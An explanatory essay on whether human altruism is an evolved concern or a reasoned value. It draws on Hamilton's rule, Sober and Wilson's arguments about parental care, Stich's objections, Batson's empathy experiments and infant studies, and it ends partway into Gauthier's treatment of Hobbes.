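# Evolved altruism and reasoned altruism: how a value a person endorses can become one of their goals

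## What it means for altruism to be evolved, wanted for its own sake, or a means

In everyday speech, altruism means helping other people for their own sake. Biologists use the word for behaviour that leaves an organism with fewer offspring and others with more, whether or not the organism has motives. Philosophers and many psychologists use it for a kind of motive. Both the biological and the psychological senses apply to humans. Their capacity to care about others evolved, and they can also reason about whom they ought to help and act on the conclusion.

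Suppose a cyclist Ana has never met crashes in front of her, and she runs to help him before she has thought about it. She also gives a tenth of her income every month to a charity that prevents malaria. She started donating because a friend gave her an argument she could find nothing wrong with. Her motive for helping the cyclist is an evolved impulse if a psychological mechanism shaped by natural selection produced it. Her aim in donating is a reasoned value, meaning that she holds it, or at least first held it, because of an argument she accepted.

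We can ask two questions about either act. The first is why human beings have the capacity for it, which is a question about their ancestors. The second is what Ana ultimately wants when she does it, and what she wants only as a means to something else. (She wants her bank's website to load, but only so that the payment goes through.) Because of how the terms are defined, an answer to the first question does not settle the second, though it is easy to mistake one for the other. Evolutionary theory therefore does not imply the biologist Michael Ghiselin's 1974 claim, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", although on one reading it seems to.

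### Biological and psychological altruism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines behaviour as altruistic when it raises other organisms' reproductive fitness, meaning their expected number of offspring, and lowers the organism's own. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its neighbours but draws the predator's attention to itself. A sterile worker ant leaves no offspring and spends its life helping the queen reproduce, which counts as altruism whether or not the ant intends anything.

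Stich (2016) defines a behaviour as psychologically altruistic if and only if an ultimate desire for the well-being of others motivates it. A desire is ultimate if it does not depend on the belief that satisfying it will bring about something else the person wants. Philosophers call the object of such a desire a final end, and say that the person wants it for its own sake.

Caring for offspring can be altruistic in the psychological sense but not in the biological one. A mother who gets up at night to feed her baby may want only the baby's comfort, but feeding the baby also raises her own reproductive fitness, so the act is not biologically altruistic. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made this point in 1998, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts. If a father feeds his child only because he wants someone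 to support him in old age, the feeding still raises his fitness, but it is not psychologically altruistic.

An ant can be biologically altruistic without being psychologically altruistic, and so can a person. Suppose a man gives up having children to help raise his sister's, solely because she has promised him her house. He has fewer offspring and she has more, so his behavior is biologically altruistic even though his motive is not.

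Ana's acts are harder to classify than they look. If running into the road carries some risk of death, and the cyclist lives to have children because of her, the act may well be biologically altruistic, whatever her motive. The monthly payments may or may not reduce the number of children she can afford. Finding out whether they do would not help her friend understand what she wants.

Social scientists also use the word in other senses. One, common in experimental economics, is what Christine Clavien and Michel Chapuisat call preference altruism in a 2013 review. In this sense, an action is altruistic if it results from a preference for improving the welfare of others at some cost to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a preference can be instrumental. Ana's payments would be altruistic in this sense even if she cared about other people's welfare only because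 contributing to it made her feel good. So an experiment in which people give money away can establish preference altruism without showing whether they are psychologically altruistic.

### Why a gene for helping can spread

Biological altruism seems as if it should disappear. A monkey that stays silent benefits from its neighbours' alarm calls without taking the risk of calling, so silent monkeys should leave more offspring each generation until no callers remain.

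Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, explained how altruism can evolve by tracking the spread of genes rather than the success of the individual animal. He compared a gene G, which tends to make its carriers help others, with an alternative g, which has no effect. G will spread if, on average, the helping adds genes to the population's gene pool that include a higher proportion of G than the pool already has. Helping a random neighbour does not do this, but helping a relative can, because a relative is more likely to carry G. The benefit has to be large enough to make up for the cases in which the relative does not carry G.

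Biologists now usually write the condition, Hamilton's rule, as

rB > C

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the actor, and r is the coefficient of relatedness between them. Benefit and cost are in units of fitness. The coefficient is the probability that actor and recipient share genes at a given place in the genome that are copies of a single gene in a common ancestor. Suppose that an act of help costs the helper one expected offspring and gains the recipient three, so that C = 1 and B = 3. For a full sibling, rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and a gene for such help can spread. For a cousin, rB is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and it cannot.

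| Recipient | r | rB when B = 3 | Passes when C = 1? | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes | More than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No | More than 4 |
| Full cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No | More than 8 |

Hamilton wrote that an animal acting on this principle would give up its life to save more than two brothers, but not for fewer. He called his model crude, and proofs of the rule depend on nontrivial assumptions. *Relatedness and altruism*, a post on a philosophy blog, raises the suspicion that such a simple rule might be only a rule of thumb, or hold only in special cases.

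An animal does not need to know who its relatives are or do the multiplication. A bird that feeds whatever chick is in its nest will mostly feed its own young, though cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Altruism can also evolve without kinship, provided that those who receive help are helpers more often than chance would make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a small game in which individuals meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, two selfish individuals get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. Let p be the proportion of altruists in the population. If pairs form at random, an altruist averages 11p, while a selfish individual averages 20p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 15p. The selfish average is larger for every value of p, so altruism dies out. If individuals always meet their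 own type, altruists get 11 and selfish individuals get 5, so altruism takes over.

Helping can also evolve through reciprocity, because it can benefit the helper when individuals meet repeatedly, recognise each other and return favours. However, help that brings the helper a net benefit over its lifetime is not biologically altruistic.

The cyclist is unrelated to Ana and she will probably never see him again, so neither route directly explains her impulse to help him. One possible explanation is that the impulse responds to cues, such as a nearby cry of pain, and that the people near her distant ancestors were usually kin or people who would be around to return the favour. This hypothesis may be wrong in detail, but such a mechanism could make Ana care about a stranger even though helping strangers did not contribute to the mechanism's spread.

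### Chains of desire and belief

The questions about what Ana wants concern one person's mind and not her ancestry. Philosophers commonly answer them with an account of practical reasoning on which it is a causal process: a desire and a belief together produce, or keep going, a further desire. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, someone wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to the bar on Main Street. The new desire can combine with another belief to yield another desire, until the person wants to do something so simple that they just do it. Ana's monthly payment might come about like this:

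1. She wants fewer children to die of malaria.
2. She believes that bed nets prevent malaria, so she wants families at risk to have bed nets.
3. She believes that the charity delivers bed nets, so she wants the charity to have more money.
4. She believes that a bank transfer will give it more money, so she wants to make the transfer, and she makes it.

Everything she wants from the second step onwards is a subgoal, something she wants because she believes it serves something else she wants. Not all her desires can be subgoals, because the chain would then go back forever or form a circle. She must therefore want some things for their own sake, and these desires are her ultimate desires. Her ultimate desires, her subgoals and the beliefs that link them make up her goal system.

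The list puts a desire about children at the top, but the same payment could serve a different ultimate desire. Perhaps Ana ultimately wants to feel good about herself, and saving children is her way of doing so. That would make the payment egoistic. Or perhaps she ultimately wants to do her duty, and believes that her duty is to give. That desire is neither self-interested nor a desire for anyone's well-being, so neither the egoist nor the defender of psychological altruism would have described her correctly. This possibility deserves more attention for the payments than for the rescue, because an argument that one ought to give might well lead a person to give out of duty.

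A definition from Sober and Wilson (2000) helps to identify which desire is at the top. In *Résumé de « Unto Others »*, a French translation of their summary of their own book, they say that a person wants m solely as a means to e if and only if she wants m, she wants e, and she wants m only because she believes that getting m will help her to get e. This suggests a rough test for whether a desire is a subgoal, which is to see whether it goes away when the person loses that belief. Suppose Ana learns that the charity has been leaving its nets in a warehouse. If she stops wanting to fund it, funding it was a subgoal. If she still wants fewer children to die of malaria and looks for another charity, that desire did not depend on her beliefs about this one.

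The test is rough. A desire can outlive its support for a while out of habit, as when someone keeps saving after the debt is paid off. A desire can also have more than one support. Sober and Wilson use the example of pain, which people want to avoid because they dislike how it feels, and which many of them also realise impairs them in other ways. If they stopped believing that pain impairs them, they would still want to avoid it, even though that belief had been one of their reasons. This is why the definition includes the word "only". Finally, a desire that survives the test may still be a means to something the test didn't rule out. Ana may go on caring about malaria after she learns that nobody will thank her for it. That is evidence against her caring in order to be thanked, but she may still care in order to think well of herself.

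The wording of the definitions also raises a difficulty. In the encyclopedia's account, a desire is "ultimate" only if practical reasoning neither produces nor sustains it. Read strictly, this means that nothing Ana first wanted as a means could later become a final end, because practical reasoning produced her desire for it. Sober and Wilson's formula is in the present tense and concerns what the desire depends on now. To avoid settling by definition whether a means can become an end, we have to go by what sustains the desire at the time of asking.

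### Organisms execute adaptations

Even if helping spread because it served reproduction, an organism need not have reproduction as its ultimate goal and concern for others as a subgoal. The standard argument for this comes from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they argue that individual organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". Selection acted over many generations and left behind mechanisms that, together with an organism's circumstances, cause its behaviour. Selection cannot adjust what the organism does in a particular situation to suit its reproductive interests.

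They illustrate the difference with Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as maximising fitness will ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness. An adaptationist will ask what mechanisms for salt preference humans have, if any, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and the opportunities to get it in the Pleistocene. The adaptationist's explanation can hold even if salting her eggs does nothing for Susan's reproduction today.

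Tooby and Cosmides allow that some evolved mechanisms work by seeking goals, but they think the goals are most likely things such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They write that surely none of the mechanisms has maximising fitness as a mentally represented goal. They think it is probably impossible to build such a goal into any computational system, though they cite biologists who see the matter somewhat differently.

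Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, accepts the main point but rejects the claim of impossibility. In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, he argues that a creature that wanted only inclusive fitness (its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness) is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures do not reproduce. On his account, humans are not like that because brains that learn from reward existed for millions of years before brains that could plan across many domains. Selection could make the taste of fat or sugar, or helping a sibling, rewarding because these were close enough to behaviour for an animal to learn from them and correlated well enough with reproduction. When our ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to get the things that already rewarded them, so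 humans ended up with many separate desires but no desire for fitness itself.

This is an informal argument with no experiment behind it, but familiar facts fit it well. People who use contraception know that it prevents pregnancy. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, another essay by Yudkowsky, adds the example of the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to scarce calories and now leads them to ice cream, even though the calories harm many of them. The taste has stayed the same, but its effect on reproduction has changed.

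In *Re: Psych/Philo: Brains want to cooperate*, an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that if altruism evolved because it contributed to fitness, "that does not mean that altruism is a *cognitive ...". This follows from the definition of a means. For Ana's concern for the cyclist to be a subgoal of reproduction, she would have to want reproductive success, believe that helping him serves it, and care about him only because of that belief. She has no such belief. People were helping each other long before the twentieth century, and nobody before then had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

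An opponent could reply that the desire and the belief are there but unconscious. If so, people's concern should weaken when they learn that it does nothing for their reproduction. Adoption is a difficult case for this reply. Parents who adopt instead of having their own children lower their biological fitness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and they generally aren't related to the child. They usually know this and still care about the child, as we would expect if their concern didn't depend on a belief about reproduction.

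However, Yudkowsky's remark removes one candidate from the top of Ana's chain without supplying another. Natural selection could have produced people who help because they want others to be well, or people who help because the sight of suffering upsets them and they want the upset to stop. Sober and Wilson argue that selection more likely produced direct concern, at least in parents, but the difference between executing an adaptation and pursuing fitness does not settle which motive it produced.

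### Where a desire came from and what it rests on now

Desires can come from innate disposition, from reasoning, or from learning, as when adults praise a child for sharing and the child comes to want to share. Piccinini and Schulz (2019), in *The Ways of Altruism*, classify altruistic motives by differences of this sort. Ana's rush towards the cyclist probably came partly from innate disposition and partly from learning, while her payments began with reasoning. But the origin of a desire does not by itself determine whether she now wants something for its own sake or as a means. For example, an innate disposition might make her want relief from her own distress, in which case helping would be an evolved subgoal.

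Reasoning is the more puzzling source. In the chain from malaria to the bank transfer, it only produced means to something Ana already wanted. Her friend's argument may likewise have only shown her a new way to serve a concern for children she already had. Or it may have given her a new aim, and it is not obvious how an argument could do that. Suppose instead that she began giving to keep her friend's respect. Could she come to care about the children for their own sake, so that she would keep giving even if her friend lost interest?

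Ana can reflect on her impulse to run to help people in trouble, approve of it, and want it to guide her in future. This reflective endorsement might change the basis of the impulse, or it might only add a second desire alongside it.

Some of this can be tested. If reasoned values guide action, moral arguments ought to change what people do as well as what they say. If impulse and reasoned value differ in kind, researchers might be able to tell them apart in brain studies. Researchers can also ask whether a value that lasts is still about the same thing. Ana began by giving to help children at risk of malaria. After ten years of reading and reflection, she may still say that she cares about "those in need" but mean quite different beings.

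## The view that altruism rests on evolved concern for others

One answer to the questions about Ana is that natural selection gave humans a direct concern for others, and that reasoning only steers it. When the cyclist crashed, Ana wanted him to be all right for his own sake. She wants children to be all right too, and she learned from her friend's argument that a monthly payment could help some of them. The argument did not create her concern. If her friend had made the same argument to someone who cared about nobody, it would have changed only that person's beliefs.

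Someone who holds this view has to show that reasoning alone cannot motivate people, and that people sometimes want others to be well for its own sake. They also need evidence that this concern comes from natural selection and not just from upbringing.

### Hume on reason and desire

The claim about reasoning comes from the philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can never give anyone a motive to act. Some reasoning concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the total will not make him pay unless he wants to settle his debts. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects. It can show Ana that bed nets prevent malaria, but she would not act on this unless she cared whether people caught it.

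Hume also argued that reason cannot oppose a desire. We use reason to find out what is true or false, and a desire, unlike a belief, cannot be either because it does not represent the world as being a certain way. We can call a desire unreasonable only because of a belief that comes with it. If Ana wants to fund a charity because she believes it distributes its nets, when it actually leaves them in a warehouse, her mistake is her belief about the charity.

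Hume counted benevolence and kindness to children among the "instincts originally implanted in our natures", so he did not think people are purely selfish. He had no explanation for where these instincts came from, but a modern defender of the view can say that natural selection produced them.

Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel reject Hume's argument because they think that recognising a reason can itself produce a desire. If Hume was right, every altruistic act depends on some desire that reasoning did not produce, but that desire could be self-interested. His argument therefore does not rule out the view of the French writer La Rochefoucauld, quoted in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), that even the most disinterested love is "a kind of bargain" in which we expect to gain.

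### Which kind of parent selection would favour

Sober and Wilson tried to answer the egoist by asking which motives natural selection was more likely to produce. They used the example of parental care because human children need years of extensive help, and parents who failed to give it would have had few grandchildren. Selection must therefore have strongly influenced whatever makes parents provide it. Sober and Wilson also assumed that parents feed and protect their children partly because they want them to live and be healthy. This leaves open whether parents want this for its own sake.

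Sober and Wilson compared two designs for a parent. *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) sets out their definitions. An altruistic parent does something if and only if she believes it will do the most for her children's welfare. A hedonistic parent does something if and only if she believes it will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain. Hedonism is only one form of egoism, but Sober and Wilson thought it the hardest to refute. A hedonistic parent could evolve to look after her children if she felt good when they did well and bad when they did badly.

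Suppose a baby wakes up hungry at night. The altruistic parent believes that the baby needs feeding, wants to do what is best for the baby, and gets up. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes what would have to happen in a hedonistic parent:

1. She comes to believe that the baby needs help.
2. This belief makes her feel bad.
3. She notices that she feels bad and that the baby's need is the reason.
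4. She believes that if she does what is most helpful for the baby, she will stop feeling bad.
5. Since she wants to stop feeling bad, she wants to do what is most helpful, and she gets up.

Stich also describes a simpler hedonist, who helps because she believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't.

Sober and Wilson considered three things that affect which design evolves. Some ancestors must have had the design, or selection would have had nothing to favour. The design should not use much more energy than its rivals, and it should do its job reliably. They saw no reason to think that the altruistic design was less likely to have appeared among ancestors or that it used more energy, so their case depends on reliability.

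Sober and Wilson thought that a hedonistic parent could fail in ways that an altruistic parent could not. She might be so exhausted one night that she knows the baby is hungry but feels little about it. Her pleasure at seeing her children do well must also exceed the pleasure of eating ice cream or having her temples massaged, and they suggested that arranging this might take "some tricky engineering".

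Stich answers both points by comparing parental care with fear. Fear also depends on a link between belief and feeling, and it has to be the right strength. A tiger on the path should frighten you far more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run away. In principle, we could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect ourselves from danger instead of the feeling. But we evolved fear, and parental care may have evolved to rely on feelings too. Stich adds a point from the philosopher Edouard Machery: an altruistic parent has many other ultimate desires, so her desire to help her child also has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

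Sober and Wilson also argued that a parent with both altruistic and hedonistic motives would care for their children more reliably than a parent with only hedonistic ones, because each motive could act as a backup for the other, like the backup systems in spacecraft. Stich replies that backups also have disadvantages and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. People have only one heart and one liver, for example. Sober and Wilson gave no reason to think that the benefits of a second motive for parental care would have outweighed its disadvantages.

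### A belief that evidence cannot remove

Stich takes another of their arguments much more seriously. People tend to give up a means when they find that it doesn't work. A hedonistic parent might nurse her sick son for months, even though this makes her more miserable than leaving him with someone else would. If she can learn from experience, she should come to doubt that helping him makes her feel better, and so lose her reason to help. An altruistic parent wants her son to get well, so she would still have a reason to nurse him after learning that it makes her miserable.

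Stich points out that one disappointment need not have this effect. If the parent decides that she gave the wrong medicine, she will still believe that helping her son properly would bring relief. But this is an ordinary belief about cause and effect, and she might lose it through bad luck, misleading evidence or a strange theory. Her care for her child would then end. Stich calls this argument powerful and original.

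He is not persuaded, because the mind may contain states that work like beliefs but that evidence can hardly change. He calls these states sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of belief. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, a speaker's mind represents the rules of her grammar, and these rules guide her speech even if her opinions about grammar are entirely mistaken. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke have proposed that young children have innate "core beliefs" about physical objects. If they are right, these beliefs persist and affect how people perform in experiments even after people have learned theories that contradict them.

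Suppose that the parent's assumption that she will feel bad if she doesn't help her child is one of these states. She could then be miserable nursing her child for years and still hold that assumption. She would still want to help as a means to her own comfort, but her desire would be as dependable as an altruistic parent's. Natural selection would then not favor altruism for being more reliable. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out that parents are like this.

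Armin Schulz defends Sober and Wilson against Stich's objections in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). He argues that some of these objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to establish everything Stich wants. He concludes that Stich has given no reason to abandon the view that evolutionary theory has advanced the debate.

Schulz's conclusion has some merit. Sober and Wilson claimed only that selection was unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives, and this may be true even if an egoistic design was possible. The egoistic parent needs the protected assumption, an extra part that the altruistic parent can do without. However, selection tends to build on what already exists, and animals responded to pleasure and pain long before there were human parents. Without some estimate of how likely each design was to evolve, it's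 hard to get more than weak support for altruism from this argument.

Brunero raises a more general problem. Selection acts on what parents do. A parent might always do what she thinks best for her children, but only because it brings her warm feelings and spares her guilt. She would behave exactly like an altruistic parent, so selection could not favour one over the other. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, psychologists should be able to detect the difference. But Sober and Wilson turned to evolution because they thought psychological experiments had failed to settle the matter.

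Brunero also doubts that rewards of this kind would make the parent an egoist. In his example, Barry wants his father to be healthy, and the desire gives him a warm feeling. The feeling may explain why he has the desire, but Barry has no belief that connects the two, and he isn't using his father's health to get the feeling. He differs from an addict who helps people because he knows he will get heroin only if he does. The addict's helping fits Sober and Wilson's definition of a means, but Barry's concern for his father does not.

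This distinction is useful to anyone who thinks concern for others evolved. Pleasure could have helped produce or sustain that concern without being what the person wants.

### Watching Elaine

In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010) find neither side's evolutionary arguments convincing, but they think experiments have made real progress. The social psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran most of these experiments.

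In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) explain how behaviour can reveal what someone ultimately wants. In their example, Suzie loves music and is suddenly very attentive to Frank, who has money. She may like Frank, or she may want him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she invites John instead of Frank, Frank can be fairly sure that she was after the concert. We can't tell from a single act that serves two goals which one is ultimate, but we can find out by seeing what the person does when they can reach one without the other.

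Batson wanted to know what people want when they help out of empathy. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings directed towards someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes it from personal distress, such as alarm and upset. People who feel more empathy tend to help more. A preregistered 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed this link with 680 online participants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But an egoist can accept the link, because empathy may be unpleasant and people may help to stop feeling it.

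Batson gave people a way to end their own distress without helping. In the first experiment in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), 44 female students watched a woman called Elaine receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. They thought they were seeing her live, but Elaine was an actor in a recording. She looked uncomfortable, and after the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

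The researchers varied how easily students could avoid watching Elaine. They told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

If empathy makes people want only to end their own discomfort, students with high empathy should help less when they can simply leave. If it makes them want Elaine to stop suffering, they should help either way, because leaving does nothing for Elaine. Both accounts predict that students with low empathy will mostly leave when they can. These percentages of students agreed to take the shocks:

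| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The students with low empathy behaved as though they wanted relief for themselves, while those with high empathy did not. But with eleven students in each group, the gap between 91% and 82% is one person, so the experiment alone would deserve little weight. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in a psychology magazine, reports more than half a dozen experiments with this logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson's group varied the need and the way of making escape easy, and usually found the same pattern.

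As they had predicted, there was one exception. When they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who reported a good deal of empathy helped less if they could leave. Batson can explain this by saying that these students wanted Elaine to be spared but wanted even more to avoid the pain themselves. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the concern has limits. It also means that an egoistic pattern of helping doesn't count against his hypothesis when helping is very unpleasant.

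### Other things the helpers might have wanted

The students with high empathy may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left. If so, taking her place might have been the best way to feel better even when they could leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by varying how easily participants believed they could stop thinking about the person in need. Those who felt empathy still helped when they believed it would be easy.

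The helpers might also have acted out of fear of what others would think. In 1986, Fultz and colleagues, Batson among them, asked students to read notes from a lonely first-year student named Janet, either objectively or while imagining how she felt. They then offered the students a chance to spend time with her. One group was told that no one, including Janet, would know if they refused, while the other expected Janet and the experimenter to know. Students who had imagined how Janet felt offered more time than those who had read objectively, whether or not anyone would find out.

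Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. This could explain the results with Elaine, because people who leave no longer see her suffer but may still be sad. In one experiment, Cialdini's group gave participants a harmless placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants believed helping could not make them less sad, and those with high empathy helped less. Batson and colleagues responded in 1989 with experiments in which some participants expected something else to improve their mood soon. These participants had less need to cheer themselves up by helping, but when their empathy was high they helped about as much as the others. The two sets of results point to different conclusions, though Batson's are hard to explain if helpers only want to be less sad.

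In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues suggested that people who feel close to someone stop distinguishing clearly between that person and themselves. Helping the other person would then be a way of helping oneself. They measured this sense of oneness by asking participants to choose from pairs of circles with increasing overlap, and to rate how readily they would use the word "we" for themselves and the person in need. They found that oneness predicted helping and that empathy had no effect of its own. Batson and colleagues replied that the studies' methods were flawed, and found a clear effect of empathy in two experiments designed to avoid those flaws.

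Another problem is that the circles measure how close or alike people feel, which is different from believing that they are the same person. A woman who saves at 30 for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the one who spends the money. Ana's rescue would be self-interested in the same way only if she believed that she and the cyclist were literally one person. The philosopher Joshua May observes that a person who thought he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

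Batson concluded that no known egoistic explanation fits all the evidence. According to the encyclopedia, this conclusion is premature, because participants who believed that God punishes people for ignoring those in need could have helped Janet for selfish reasons even if no other person would know. Stich's protected assumption, which evidence cannot change, causes a similar difficulty. If a person's mind assumes in this way that only helping will make her feel better, telling her that she will soon forget Elaine will not alter the assumption. Stich introduced this kind of state to explain care for one's own children. Showing that people also have one for strangers whose questionnaire answers resemble their own would require a further argument.

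Some helping may not come from any goal. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), whose proposal the encyclopedia describes, think that people sometimes help out of habit, because others rewarded them for it in the past, and sometimes through inborn responses that helped their ancestors reproduce. Ana started running before she had thought about it. If her running was such an inborn response, it was an evolved impulse, but neither altruistic nor egoistic in the psychological sense. The experiments with Elaine are better evidence of an evolved *desire*, since the students had to weigh what they would do. However, the students were adults, so they could have learned to care over the previous twenty years or so.

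### Toddlers and infants

If concern for others is part of human nature, we might expect to see it in young children, who have had less time to learn it. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of 18 months will help an adult they hardly know. In one task, an experimenter drops a clothespin and reaches for it without success, and the child crosses the room to pick it up. Children help without being asked or rewarded, even when their parents are out of the room, and they will leave a new toy or climb over obstacles to do it. When Warneken and Tomasello rewarded children for helping, the children became less likely to help later without a reward, which suggests that they hadn't originally been helping to get one.

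Even so, these experiments do much less than Batson's to exclude selfish motives. The children may have wanted approval. Young children do not seem to manage their reputations in a sophisticated way, so they are less likely to have been calculating how to win approval, but a toddler can enjoy a smile without much calculation. Their parents may also have rewarded them for helping long before the experiments. In that case, Piccinini and Schulz would still allow that the children could have an ultimate desire to help, but would call it "non-classical" altruism, because the children acquired the desire through a learning process that evolved for the learner's own benefit.

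Researchers have looked for earlier signs in infants who cannot yet help anyone. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The study became well known as evidence that people begin to judge others' behaviour in their first year.

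A much larger study did not find this preference. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues coordinated 37 laboratories on five continents, which tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the version with a climber, 49.34% of the infants chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. The effect in this task may be absent, much smaller than it first seemed, or present only at a later age. This result is a good reason to stop citing the hill study as evidence of inborn goodwill. It doesn't undermine the research on toddlers, though, because choosing a character who helped is different from helping.

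How early a behaviour appears is only a rough guide to whether it is innate. An innate trait can appear years after birth, as adult teeth do, and children of 18 months have already learned a good deal from other people, including words of their language. Still, because children start helping so early, teaching can have played only a limited part, and elaborate moral reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. Warneken and colleagues have also found some spontaneous helping in chimpanzees, which suggests that the tendency may be older than our species.

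An innate disposition might make children quick to learn a desire for others' welfare from the people around them, rather than supply that desire fully formed. Stich argued in 2016 that even if some or all human groups contain psychological altruists, evolution alone may not explain why. The evidence from children is compatible both with an evolved concern that needs little learning and with an evolved readiness to learn such concern from their culture.

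Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, give a reason to expect several such dispositions instead of one. They suggest that biologists look for mental machinery designed to deliver benefits to others, whether or not the helper loses anything by it. For example, someone who knows the way back to camp loses little by letting a lost companion follow her. Selection could have produced separate mechanisms for helping kin, friends and other people, each with its own triggers. If it did, evidence of an evolved concern for our own children would not show that we have one for strangers' children.

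### What the view implies about Ana's donation

If the view is right, then even before her friend began to talk, Ana wanted children not to suffer. The argument gave her new beliefs and subgoals without changing that desire. That she may feel very little on the day the payment goes out doesn't seriously count against the view. Hume held that some desires are calm, and that we know them more by what they make us do than by how they feel.

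The view also implies that the argument should work only on people who have some concern for it to redirect. This would help explain why two people can follow the same argument and agree with every factual claim in it, yet only one starts to give. Differences in evolved concern might also show up in the brain, as researchers have suggested for people who donate a kidney to a stranger.

It is harder to explain how this concern extends to children Ana will never see. In the experiment with Elaine, among students who were free to leave, 91% agreed to help when a questionnaire showed that her values and interests were similar to theirs, but only 18% did when it showed that they were different. A motive that depends so much on similarity does not seem to be a concern for children everywhere. Hume himself denied that people have a love of mankind "merely as such", apart from someone's personal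 qualities or relation to us.

Imagination could partly explain Ana's giving. People who try to imagine how someone feels report more empathy, so perhaps Ana pictured a particular child with a fever and gave out of sympathy for that child. But Dovidio and colleagues found in 1990 that when people felt empathy for a young woman about one of her problems, they helped more with that problem but not with another. If Ana's giving depended on picturing a feverish child, we might expect her to keep giving to fight malaria. Suppose her friend shows her that a vitamin charity would save more children for the same money, and she moves her donations there without picturing anyone. Sympathy for the child she imagined does not explain why she moved them.

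A defender of the view can reply that Ana had always wanted fewer children to die, whatever the cause. Or perhaps her concern became that general when she noticed that the children she had not pictured were no different in any way that mattered to her. On the second reply, her reasoning did more than find ways to get what she already wanted. Noticing that two children are alike gives her a belief, and if Hume was right, that belief could make her want to help both only if she also had another desire, such as a desire to treat like cases alike. That is not a desire for anyone's well-being, and neither Batson's experiments nor the research on toddlers shows that it evolved by natural selection.

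## The view that reasoning can give a person altruistic aims

Perhaps Ana moved her donations because she judged that the children the vitamin charity helps matter as much as the ones she had pictured, and this judgement was enough to make her want to help them. Many philosophers think reasoning can move people in this way. Their claim is easy to confuse with two others, because in all three a person thinks and then helps somebody.

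One of these other claims is that helping people is usually a good way to get what we want for ourselves. Another is that people want to do what is right and can work out that helping is right. If either is true of Ana, helping the children is a subgoal, which she wants because it serves her own interests or fulfills her duty. The strongest claim is that she needs no earlier desire. She can conclude that the children's illness is a reason to help them, and come to want them to recover because of that conclusion. This desire would come from reasoning, but it would not be a subgoal, because it would not depend on a belief that their recovery will get her something else.

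### Helping because it pays

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people do every voluntary act for some good to themselves. His friend John Aubrey wrote that Hobbes once gave sixpence to an old beggar in the Strand. When a clergyman asked him why, Hobbes said that the man's misery had pained him, and that the gift relieved him as well as the beggar.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that self-interest gives each person a reason to seek peace, to give up as much freedom as others will give up in return, and to keep agreements, because everyone lives badly where nobody can trust anybody. He imagined a fool who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answered that a man who breaks his word can stay in society only if others fail to notice that he can't be trusted, and he can't count on them not noticing.

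David Gauthier tried to make this answer precise in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose that you and a neighbour can each help the other or not, and that you benefit as follows:

| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 2 | 0 |
| You don't help | 3 | 1 |

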